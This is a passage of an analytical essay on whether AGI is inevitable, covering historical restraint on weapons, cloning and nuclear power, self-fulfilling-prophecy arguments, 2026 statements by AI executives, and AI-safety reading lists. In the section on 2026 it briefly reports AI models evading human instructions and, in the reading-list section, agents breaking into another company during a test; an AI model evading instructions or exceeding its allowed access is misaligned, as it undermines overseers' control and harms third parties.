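The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing or possessing such weapons, came into force in 1975. The Soviet Union co-sponsored the convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not acknowledge the programme until 1992.

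The convention has no inspectors, and a laboratory that studies diseases to cure them can look much like one that studies them to spread them. Soviet leaders could therefore expect to get away with cheating. AI Impacts cites their programme as the best example of a government secretly doing what most people consider unethical.

Grace includes biological weapons on her list but wonders whether they just aren't useful. Germs act slowly, are hard to aim and can infect the side that released them, and a country with nuclear weapons already has a deterrent. This would explain why the United States gave them up so readily. But Soviet leaders, who also had nuclear weapons, evidently thought biological ones were worth a great deal of money and the risk of being found out. The two governments had much the same alternatives but disagreed about the technology's value, so we can't infer that value from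 its physical properties.

The Soviet breach is the most worrying of these precedents for anyone who hopes for a treaty on AGI, because it lasted about seventeen years under a convention that almost everyone supported. An AGI project would be easier to detect as long as it needed an enormous data centre, but it might be finished in far less time.

### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

People once talked about human cloning much as they now talk about AGI. In *The myth of technological inevitability*, Karpf revisited issues of the magazine WIRED published after Dolly the sheep was cloned in 1996. In 1998 the physicist Richard Seed wrote in the magazine that cloning was inevitable and that someone else would do it if he didn't. A cover story in February 2001 predicted that someone would clone a human within 12 months. The president of a biotechnology company told the magazine that cloning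 a human was "too bloody easy" and that somebody had probably done it already. No human clone has been confirmed in the thirty years since Dolly.

Karpf thinks these forecasters had a false picture of science, in which a lone genius breaks the rules and drags everyone else into the future. Cloning Dolly took 277 attempts. An American university team trying to clone a person would have had to work without federal money, lie to its ethics board for years, and hope that none of its members talked. Everyone on the team would have risked their career. Private investors might have funded the team instead, but Karpf notes that they rarely pay for basic research before it is clear whether anything will come of it.

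This explains why cloning stalled, but it gives little reason to expect that AGI will too. AGI developers don't have to hide their work from their employers, and investors have already given them hundreds of billions of dollars. Karpf also says that the case for cloning people was never very compelling, which fits Barnett and colleagues' explanation. A couple who want a child have other ways to have one, and a government that wants a stronger country would have to wait for the clones to grow up.

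Heritable gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit, could prevent some inherited diseases, though parents can often avoid those by screening embryos instead. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Grace considers genetic manipulation of humans a notable example of restraint, because many countries have avoided it without an explicit agreement, even though using it might make them more competitive.

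He Jiankui's experiment shows that norms and laws can survive a violation. As far as anyone knows, three gene-edited children have been born, and most scientists still refuse to do such work. A ban on AGI might not survive a violation so well. If one group built a system that others could copy, or that nobody could control, punishing the group afterwards would not undo what it had done.

### Nuclear power

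Countries have treated nuclear power very differently, so they offer a test of the claim that countries give it up because they have substitutes. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) compares several countries. France, which had little oil, responded to the 1973 oil crisis by building reactors, and now gets about 70% of its electricity from them. That is what Barnett and colleagues would predict. But Italy also imports most of its fuel, and it closed all four of its plants by 1990 after a referendum that followed the Chernobyl disaster. In 2011, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, 94% of Italian voters rejected a plan to build new ones.

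The United States never banned nuclear power, but safety regulators made it very expensive. Reactors started in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build and cost nine times as much as those from the 1960s. Heninger estimates that, under better regulation, replacing coal with nuclear power for a fifth of American electricity would save $16 billion and prevent about 20,000 deaths from air pollution each year.

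The money saved is only about 4% of what Americans spend on electricity, so Barnett and colleagues are right that coal costs little more. The deaths are a much larger loss, but they don't appear in an electricity company's accounts. Germany's decision to close its reactors was similar. According to a study that Heninger cites, closing half of them cost $3.4 billion a year in running costs and climate damage, and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year. The benefit, from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, was worth $0.2 billion.

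The price comparison is also affected by the restraint it is supposed to explain. Engineers usually learn to build things more cheaply as they build more of them, and AI Impacts finds that nuclear plants followed this pattern until about 1970. After that, regulations and protests led companies to build fewer plants, so they learned less. Construction costs in South Korea are now about a quarter of those in the United States. People who say Americans gave up nuclear power because it had no great advantage may therefore have cause and effect partly reversed.

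Restraint can also weaken when demand grows. Technology companies have turned to nuclear power for their data centres, as the Kleinman Center's *An Atomic Solution to AI's Energy Needs* describes. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* argues that the supposed AI race with China has become a pretext for discarding Cold War safety thresholds. If the nuclear revival continues, it will support a weaker version of Barnett and colleagues' rule, that restraint gets harder as a technology becomes more valuable.

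### How AGI compares

| Technology | Expected benefit | Substitutes | Capable actors | Ease of detection | How long restraint has held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Deterrence and military power | An ally's weapons; strong conventional forces | Dozens of states | Tests are easy to detect, early work is harder | Most capable states still abstain; nine are armed; no use in war since 1945 |
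| Biological weapons | Mass casualties at low cost, with doubtful military value | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Many states, perhaps small groups | Hard | Treaty in force since 1975, with a large Soviet breach |
| Human cloning and heritable gene editing | Genetically related children; less inherited disease | Fertility treatment; embryo screening | Many well-equipped laboratories | Hard unless someone talks | No confirmed clone since Dolly in 1996; gene editing breached in 2018 |
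| Nuclear power | Reliable electricity with little pollution | Coal, gas, hydroelectricity, wind, solar | Many states and large companies | Very easy | In Italy, since 1990; in France, never attempted |
| AGI | Automation of most work; possibly military dominance | Specialised AI, for many tasks | A few companies, more if costs fall | Data centres are easy to find, their purpose is harder to establish | No lasting attempt |

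AGI is most like nuclear weapons in its expected benefits and in the fear that a rival will get it first. A large AI data centre is as conspicuous as a nuclear power plant, and AI Impacts expects the lessons of nuclear power to apply better if powerful AI continues to need such facilities. But a data centre's purpose is harder to determine than a reactor's, which makes AGI more like biological weapons in that respect. AGI is also easier to give up in one way, as cloning was, because nobody has to part with something they already own.

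Two other differences make AGI harder to restrain than any of these technologies. First, its developers can quickly capture much of the value they create. A reader of *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* points out that a company can train and sell an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later, so politicians will find it harder to support strict rules than they did with nuclear power. Second, preventing half of all nuclear power plants prevents about half of their waste, but if a single AGI system could endanger everyone, preventing half of the projects might achieve very little.

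### Choosing cases and explaining exceptions

Neither side's list can show how often restraint succeeds. AI Impacts looked for cases in which people had resisted a technology, and Barnett and colleagues chose cases in which people had failed to. If governments had seriously tried to stop 100 technologies and succeeded with 50, each side could have filled a long list without using any of the other's examples.

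We have probably forgotten many cases of restraint, because a rejected weapon may leave only a memo rather than factories, test sites and victims. Some of the cases we do remember may not be restraint at all. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a ten-gigaton bomb, over 600,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and nobody built it. Officials may have been horrified, but they may also have seen no target that required such a bomb, in which case the example isn't evidence that people can resist temptation.

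Drago complains that Barnett and colleagues can explain away any exception to their rule, and this is hardest to answer when they judge a technology's value in hindsight. A fair test would use what governments and companies believed at the time about a technology's advantages and substitutes, and would set a deadline for the rule's prediction to come true. Nuclear weapons in 1963 would have met the rule's conditions as well as any technology has. Kennedy, reasoning much as Barnett and colleagues do, feared that there would be up to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, which did not happen.

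They could say that the bomb turned out to be less useful than people thought, since no country has used one in war since 1945. That may be true, but AGI could also turn out to be less useful to its owner than people think, and then their rule would no longer predict that somebody will build it. Grace makes a stronger version of this point. If a kind of AI would probably destroy whoever built it, it is worth less than nothing to them, so no economic force pushes them to build it, although they might still do so by mistake.

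Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, objects to any inference from the past about the limits of coordination. He grants that humanity is not a very coordinated agent, but thinks that it may be becoming one, and that a civilization able to act on its intentions could choose among technologies. His argument does show that a lack of precedent doesn't prove that coordination is impossible, but it's hard to know how much weight to give it, because a trend towards better coordination is no easier to extrapolate than a trend in computing.

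### Delay, limits on use and renunciation

Much of the disagreement about these cases comes from treating three kinds of restraint as one: delaying a technology, letting people have it but restricting what they do with it, and giving it up for good.

In 1974, biologists paused certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They agreed on safety guidelines the following year at a conference at Asilomar in California, and most of the work resumed. Restrictions on nuclear weapons mainly limit their use and who may own them. South Africa gave up its bombs but could build new ones. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise to give up a whole class of weapons, but the Soviet Union kept developing them in secret after it joined.

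A limit on use would not prevent AGI, because the system would already exist, but a delay would prevent it for as long as the delay lasted. Barnett and colleagues treat delay as a small concession. Grace thinks people who worry about AI often make a similar mistake, reasoning that a delay might as well not happen if it can't last forever. A fifty-year delay would make a great difference to people alive today, and it would prove wrong anyone who had said that AGI was, in Borretti's terms, 50-inevitable.

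No historical case can prove that a society has given up a technology for good, because we have only seen how long the restraint has lasted so far. Suppose the restraint on human cloning has the same chance of breaking down each year. If that chance were 10%, the restraint would have had only about a 4% chance of surviving the thirty years since Dolly the sheep, so 10% is probably too high. If it were 2%, the restraint would have had about a 55% chance of lasting this long, and would have about a 13% chance of lasting another century. The record so far is therefore compatible with somebody eventually cloning a human.

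The annual chance of a breakdown would probably rise if better algorithms reduced the number of chips AGI required. But it could fall if countries became better at inspection, or if an accident frightened them. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, voters and governments gave up reactors they had already paid for.

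## Whether the claim helps to bring about what it predicts

Several critics argue that the claim that AGI is inevitable could be self-fulfilling. If enough people believe it, they say, people will fund AGI, work on it and stop trying to prevent it because restraint seems hopeless.

The sociologist Robert Merton, who also studied multiple discoveries, named this kind of process the "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. In one of his examples, customers of a financially sound bank hear a rumour that it is about to fail, so they rush to withdraw their money. No bank can repay everyone at once, so the bank fails. The rumour was false at first, but the customers made it true by acting on it.

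### From belief to AGI

Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors have come to believe it is. Critics of the AI industry have described this process in more detail.

1. Influential people come to believe that AGI is coming whatever anyone does.
2. Investors therefore fund it, and researchers join the companies that are building it.
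3. Governments put off regulation, because they don't want to handicap their own companies in a race that somebody is going to win.
4. Each company and country tries to be first.
5. AGI becomes more likely, or arrives sooner, than if nobody had held the belief.

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, calls this "the manufacture of inevitability" in his essay for Noema. He adds that pursuing AGI takes money and talent away from other research, such as work on AI systems whose decisions people can understand. That leaves fewer alternatives to choose from, which makes the prediction more likely to come true.

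The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, focuses more on governments. In *The AGI Mythology* (2025), it argues that talk of a race with its own momentum gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the harm that existing AI systems cause. It also says that the United States government, under both Biden and Trump, has helped American companies to get ahead in the race.

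Investment could make a forecast of AGI come true. Suppose that investors will put $100 billion into AGI if they think it has at least a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, and $10 billion otherwise. Suppose also that the chance is 80% with $100 billion and 20% with $10 billion. A forecast of 80% and a forecast of 20% would then each be accurate if investors believed it, because the first would lead them to spend $100 billion and the second $10 billion.

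Belief can't produce a technology that is out of reach. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, a broad programme to advance AI. The AI Now Institute recounts that its supporters hoped for new military capabilities and worried that Japan would dominate the field, much as Americans now worry about China. The programme still failed to meet its own goals.

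O'Sullivan notes that since at least the mid-twentieth century, researchers and futurists have been promising human-level AI in a couple of decades. He thinks such a date suits the industry because it is close enough to justify investment now and distant enough to put off accountability. But this record is also awkward for him, because decades of making the prediction were not enough to make it come true.

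The belief that AGI is inevitable has a more direct effect when countries are rivals. In the two-country game described earlier, a country that puts the chance of disaster at 10% should hold back only if it is more than 69% confident that its rival will too. If two such countries are each 75% confident, both hold back and each gets a payoff of 3. Now suppose commentators persuade each government that the other will probably build AGI whatever happens, and each government's confidence that its rival will hold back falls to 60%. Both countries then race, and each has an expected payoff of only 0.8. The technology and the danger are the same as before, but each government can cite its rival's behaviour as proof that the commentators were right.

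If two countries were in a prisoner's dilemma, the commentators would make no difference, because both countries would race anyway. The belief matters most where people might otherwise have held back. Anyone who says that belief in AGI's inevitability will bring AGI about therefore implies that, without the belief, people might not have built it. If AGI is already inevitable in the collective sense, the belief can affect only when it arrives and who builds it.

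### Who gains from the claim

O'Sullivan and the AI Now Institute both stress that the claim is useful to the people who make it. O'Sullivan writes that when technology leaders say nobody can stop progress, they mean "you can't stop us". He thinks a company that says it is building humanity's last invention can persuade investors to ignore the normal measures of business success.

The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a technology that will supposedly solve every problem takes priority over other ways of solving them. It gives the example of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate by arguing that people are not organised to solve climate change. On this reasoning, the world should build more data centres and rely on AGI to solve climate change.

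None of this makes the claim false. A drug company profits from saying that its drug works, which is a good reason to look for evidence from people with nothing to gain, but not evidence that the drug is useless. The financial interest may also result from the belief. Someone who sincerely expects AGI has a reason to found an AI company or buy shares in one, and will then profit when other people expect it too.

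Self-interest can also explain almost anything an AI executive says. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who in 2023 described some of those warning about AI as "self-interested opportunists". He meant chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from new competitors. So critics can accuse an executive of courting investors when he says that AGI is unstoppable, and of trying to keep out rivals when he asks for limits. Both accusations may be right, but an executive's motives don't show whether AGI can be stopped.

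### What would show that the belief has an effect

The main difficulty is that technical progress could cause both the belief and the behaviour. When a company releases a much better model, more people expect AGI and investors put more money into AI. Belief and spending would rise together even if the belief had no effect on spending.

O'Sullivan says that the promise of a last invention explains why Microsoft would invest $13 billion in OpenAI. But he reports that Microsoft has also built OpenAI's models into many of its commercial products. According to the AI Now Institute, the agreement between the two companies treated AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. A company that expected only very successful software might have made the same investment.

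Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, is a better example. Investors valued it at $30 billion in early 2025, when it had no product to sell, so their expectations about superintelligence must have mattered a great deal. But this shows only that people will fund a company because they think it could build superintelligence, not because they think superintelligence is inevitable.

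People's accounts of their own decisions are useful too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei explains why he decided to work on AI despite its dangers. He thought the risk depended heavily on how people built AI, rather than being fixed, and he writes that this "how" matters enormously in a world with many possible builders. Part of the plan for Anthropic was to influence the others by example, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Believing that AI was dangerous and that others could build it, he founded a company that has helped to bring more powerful AI closer. He believes the company has made the world safer. That may be true, but this would still be an example of the process that Fisher and Severini describe.

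Experiments could test part of the theory. Researchers could randomly assign people to two groups, then give one group an article that presents AGI as inevitable and the other an article that presents it as a choice. If 40% of the first group and 55% of the second then supported an international ban, the difference would be due to the articles. The result might not apply to the ministers and chief executives who make the decisions that matter most, because they have already read a great deal about AI. They would also have to make a large sacrifice to give up a lead in AI, whereas people sacrifice nothing by answering a survey.

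Historians may eventually find better evidence in the minutes of meetings where a board or cabinet considered a pause. If the members wanted a pause and rejected it only because they believed a rival would build AGI anyway, that belief affected the decision. Researchers could also look for times when opinion changed but the technology did not, for example after a persuasive essay, and compare budgets before and after.

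Any such study would have to separate the belief that AGI is near from the belief that nobody can stop it. The AI Now Institute tends to treat the two as one. It argues that warnings of catastrophe add to the boom, as promises do, because they make AI look all-powerful and encourage the United States to treat AI development as an arms race with China. Some warnings probably have this effect. Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, saying that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and then helped to found OpenAI.

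In the two-country game, however, telling a country that its rival will build AGI regardless makes it more likely to race, while convincing it that AGI is dangerous makes it more willing to hold back. The reaction to Alexandr Wang's statement that superintelligence was arriving fits this. Besides Yassamin Ansari's call for a ban, Common Dreams quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. If such demands for government action succeeded, Wang's prediction would have helped to prevent superintelligence.

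### What executives said and did in 2026

In 2026, several of the people with the most influence over AI changed what they said about it, which provides a partial test.

In January, Amodei dismissed even a substantial slowdown as untenable. The next month, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The theory of a self-fulfilling prophecy would predict this, since a company that expects its rivals to carry on sees little point in stopping alone.

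By September Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down. His essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" proposed that companies give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, that democratic governments work with the industry to govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Musk endorsed the essay. Sam Altman did too, writing, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*.

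In November Wang called on the industry to rethink its assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. Then, on 30 November, Altman and Amodei both published proposals for limiting AI. Altman, who in 2021 had called an exponential future "unstoppable", wrote that people need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to them. He conceded that this was "not a natural position" for him to be excited about.

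OpenAI wants those limits to rise as safety measures improve and people become more capable. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains that the limits would depend partly on "perplexity", which measures how well a language model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that predicting the next word is, on average, as hard as choosing between ten equally likely words. Better models have lower scores. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards. For the first threshold, it would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing.

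Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, the delay let the company move staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

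Outsiders have reasons to be sceptical. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, remarks, "If only there was someone who could do something about it." The newsletter Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to continue. In its October prospectus, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. It also kept releasing new products, one ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more ten days before its shares began trading.

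The newsletter's author still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so it is hard to say how investors judged the delay.

Even if these were real changes of course, a change of belief may not have caused them. Examples of AI models evading human instructions had put more pressure on the whole industry to slow down. METR had also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the gain coming from AI itself. Either could have persuaded executives to be more careful without changing their views on whether AGI is inevitable. Amodei says no incident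 prompted Anthropic's delay, but he doesn't deny that the new dangers influenced it.

Amodei still holds the belief that is supposed to prevent restraint. In his November essay he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but Anthropic slowed down at least a little. Wang rejects the assumption of inevitability, and Meta is still developing advanced AI. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, he says that Meta delayed its Muse model for months and invests more in safety every day, so its behaviour looks much like Anthropic's. Two companies are a tiny sample, and an executive may not say what he really thinks. But if companies whose executives hold opposite beliefs behave so similarly, profit and rivalry may explain more about these companies than any belief in inevitability does.

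The statements could still matter by changing what other people expect. If each company would slow down if the others did, a public promise from one gives the rest a reason to be more confident that it will. Amodei describes a small version of this in recruitment. Anthropic asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

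But a company that intended to race could make the same promise in the hope that its rivals would relax. Actions that outsiders can check are more convincing. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and OpenAI has decided to publish its progress on perplexity even though this is commercially sensitive. OpenAI also complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. It is in roughly the same position as a country in an assurance game that would like to hold back but can't see what the other country is doing.

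### Slowing down and stopping

Even if everyone kept these promises, they would affect the pace of AI much more than whether anyone builds AGI.

Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, the delay would use up between about an eighth and a quarter of a company's lead over China. The delay is less impressive when compared with Anthropic's own speed. If development is now twice as fast as a year ago, a company that did nothing for six weeks would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 92 weeks, compared with 104 weeks' worth without the delay.

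The waiting period would matter most if AI became able to build its own successors. If developing each model takes 180 days, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by only about 8%. But if a model could build a better one in ten days, the same wait would lengthen the cycle from ten days to 24. As long as each model was needed to build the next, a 14-day wait would allow at most about 26 generations a year, however fast development became. Amodei recommends that governments require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations.

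So the rule would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement but would not prevent AGI, since every waiting period ends. The slowdown might also be smaller than the arithmetic implies, because the company could keep using older models during the wait. *Same Song, New Ticker* adds that the rule exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and that Anthropic decides which work counts.

Amodei wants legislation that blocks the training or deployment of models above certain levels of capability until safety and security have improved to match. Such a law would amount to a ban for as long as it was enforced and nobody could meet its conditions. A government that wanted a permanent ban would need many of the same tools, including capability tests, inspectors inside the companies and the power to halt a training run. Governments that built these tools to control the pace of development would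 make a permanent ban easier to enforce later, even if the executives who proposed them don't want one.

For now, the companies building AI don't want to stop. OpenAI presents human empowerment as both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes. Amodei opposes a pause because he thinks that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build AI safely. Only his point about authoritarian states bears on whether anyone could stop AGI. The other two are reasons not to try, and people who don't want to stop provide little evidence about what would happen if they wanted to.

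The United States government does not want to stop either. The Associated Press reported that President Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI. That month, he and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, and his administration set up a channel with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomes both the accord and the channel. They could help governments and companies trust each other, but neither bars anyone from building AGI.

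Trump's refusal makes it less likely that the world will agree to a ban while he is in office. Nobody has yet attempted prevention, so his refusal does not count as a failed attempt. The closest Amodei comes is a promise that his own company would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he does not say that this would stop anyone else.

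## What newcomers are given to read, and what they need

When Amy asked LessWrong for studies or articles arguing that AGI is inevitable, nobody named one. The people who answered reasoned from incentives and the difficulty of getting everyone to cooperate. The only source linked was the psychologist Steven Pinker's writing on the evolution of war. The person who linked it had wondered as a child why people couldn't just decide not to have wars, and thinks AI is similar, with selfishness, group loyalty and poor communication leading people into conflicts that leave everyone worse off.

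The comparison with war is imperfect. Another commenter in the thread pointed out that wars are fairly rare because they usually hurt all sides from the start, whereas developers profit from more powerful AI until disaster strikes. Most of the world can also stay at peace while two countries fight, but a ban on AGI would fail if a single developer built it.

Someone else told Amy that most of the forum's users had already decided not to build AGI. Another reply corrected this to "Not to build AGI yet", because many of them would love to build it once they had a mature safety plan. This difference weakens any coalition for restraint. People who want to wait until AGI is safe can support the same ban as people who never want it, but only until they think the plan is good enough, and they probably won't all think so at the same time.

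The replies are about profit, rivalry and whether restraint would hold. Nobody argued that AGI is possible, and the one person who expected developers to succeed by 2027 didn't say why. That is understandable, since Amy already believed AGI was coming. She had also asked for sequences, but nobody recommended any. She had read parts of Eliezer Yudkowsky's original Sequences, but they are mostly about how to reason, so she would not have learned why people call AGI inevitable by finishing them.

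### What is on the beginner lists

A newcomer who looked for a reading list instead would probably find one of four.

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, publishes a reading list called *11 essential readings on AI safety, risk, and alignment*. It adds one study to an earlier version, *10 essential resources for understanding advanced AI and its risks*. The study, by Epoch AI, projects that companies can keep scaling up their systems through 2030, and that electricity and chip manufacturing are the main constraints. 80,000 Hours also now warns that many people, including its own staff, think events are unlikely to move as fast as they do in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AGI arrives soon because AI automates AI research.

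BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, offers *The Future of AI*, a free 90-minute course for people with no technical background. *The Future of AI Course*, an advertisement for it, says the course will explain why "really powerful AI could arrive this decade". BlueDot Impact's main entry course, *AGI Strategy*, takes 25 hours. Participants examine how quickly the transition to AGI could happen and what would have to go right.

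The newest outline of AGI Strategy is closer to Amy's question than the older ones. According to BlueDot Impact, it has sessions called "Competition and coordination problems" and "Pacing and alternative strategies", and one on the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test. This outline lists topics but not readings. The table below covers the required readings from four sessions of an earlier version, on the race to AGI, the intelligence explosion, whether progress will speed up, and how to prevent dangerous training.

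*Introductions to AI safety* is a list by AISafety.info, a website that answers questions about the subject. Its six top recommendations take from ten minutes to six hours to read. LessWrong's *AI Alignment Intro Materials* is for people who are already "sold" on AI risk and want to learn more, so Amy was not quite its intended reader.

The table sorts items by their main conclusion:

- An item *argues* for AGI if it mainly gives reasons to expect AGI or the progress that would lead to it.
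- It *assumes* AGI if it mainly discusses the dangers, benefits or policies that would follow, even if it also gives some reasons to expect AGI.
- It *disputes* AGI if it mainly gives reasons to doubt that AGI will come, or will come soon, or if it calls for measures to keep people from building it.
- It gives *both sides* if it presents opposing views without mainly defending one.

| List | Argues | Assumes | Both sides | Disputes |
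|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | *AI 2027*; *Situational Awareness*; *The Most Important Century*; *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*; *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*; *Gradual Disempowerment*; Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* | *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* | *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* |
| BlueDot Impact | *The AI Revolution*; *The Most Important Time in History Is Now*; *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* | *In search of a dynamist vision for safe superhuman AI*; *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*; *The Project* | *Unresolved debates about the future of AI*; *Why do people disagree about when powerful AI will arrive?*; *Common Ground between AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology* | *Urging an International AI Treaty* |
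| AISafety.info | *Four Background Claims*; *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* | *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*; *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*; *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | None | None |
| LessWrong | None | *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*; *Superintelligence FAQ* | None | None |
| **Total (27)** | 9 | 12 | 4 | 2 |

(Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is an essay about the benefits of powerful AI. It has nothing to do with the book chapter of the same name that criticizes Kurzweil.)

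The table leaves out items on other subjects, such as whether AI systems might be conscious, how to run an AI company ethically, and technical research on existing language models.

Some of these choices are debatable. Joe Carlsmith's paper on power-seeking AI argues that people will have strong incentives to build such systems, and then turns to the danger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also gives reasons to think that AI could fit a century of progress into a few years, although its main point is that people should prepare now. If both counted as arguing for AGI, the totals would be 11 and 10 instead of 9 and 12. Putting the treaty letter in the last column is generous, because it asks governments to limit AI training but doesn't predict that they could enforce the limits indefinitely.

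### What a beginner would learn from them

Twenty-one of the 27 items argue that AGI will arrive or assume it will. This is partly because the lists are meant to introduce beginners to the dangers of AGI quickly, without arguing at length that it will arrive. But a beginner could easily finish one of these lists believing that nobody seriously disputes AGI's arrival.

The disagreements that do appear are mostly about speed. In *Why Do People Disagree About When Powerful AI Will Arrive?*, Hastings-Woodhouse starts from the premise that most experts agree AGI is possible, then asks whether it is "just around the corner" or decades away. 80,000 Hours includes a discussion between Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan because they hold contrasting views about the pace of progress and its effects on society. These are good introductions to an important question, but Amy asked a different one.

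The clearest example is Ege Erdil, who wrote *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* in April 2025. 80,000 Hours calls it one of the most influential arguments against expecting AGI within the next decade. Erdil also co-founded Mechanize and co-wrote *The future of AI is already written*. So the leading sceptic on the list thinks AGI will probably take longer than most of the other writers expect, but that nobody can prevent it.

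Beginners who took the earlier BlueDot Impact course would have met more sceptics in the optional readings. Those for *Unit 2* include *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, *GPT-5: The Case of the Missing Agent* and Erdil's essay. An older *Unit 2*, on projected progress, also made *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* optional. People short of time skip optional readings, so they are likely to miss the strongest doubts.

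The timetable was similarly uneven. BlueDot Impact gave 175 minutes to the drivers of AI progress and 30 minutes to preventing dangerous training, the only one of the four sessions that directly concerns stopping anyone. BlueDot assigned two required readings for that half-hour, and one was "The Project", a chapter by Leopold Aschenbrenner about how the United States government will come to take charge of building superintelligence. A course has to choose, and participants had two hours a week to raise other views with their group. The newest outline suggests that BlueDot has since given more room to coordination.

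The item that comes closest to arguing for inevitability in the collective sense was also optional. BlueDot Impact listed *Governance of superintelligence*, a short statement that Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published for OpenAI in 2023. They wrote that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. Their reasons, given in one sentence, were the enormous benefits, the falling cost, the growing number of developers, and the direction of technology in general, each of which corresponds to a premise that needs its own argument.

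AISafety.info also has a section of quick reads, not covered in the table, which includes Ian Hogarth's *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. A beginner who looks past the six main recommendations will therefore find at least one writer who thinks people can influence the outcome.

### An essay by someone who had taken a course

*What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025) describes the gap in these courses from a student's point of view. Nate Sharpe had just finished a 12-week course on AI safety and noticed that people in the field discussed when AGI would come and whether anyone could make it safe, but took its arrival for granted. He thought it was rational not to build AGI until people were confident it was a good idea, and that hardly anyone discussed this strategy.

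While reviewing his draft, he found a series of posts from several years earlier that made many of the same points. He published the draft anyway because the idea still wasn't part of the general discussion. If a motivated student can study the subject for twelve weeks without coming across those posts, the posts are not reaching beginners.

Sharpe names four forces that push people towards AGI: competition, money, military supremacy, and a cultural belief that progress is inevitable and good. He then lists cases of restraint. Two of them are treaties that show how much restraint depends on what countries have to give up. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ended most nuclear testing in the atmosphere, but signatories could still test underground. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit. Such weapons would have been fairly easy to detect, and a failed launch could have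 spread radioactive material over the country that launched them.

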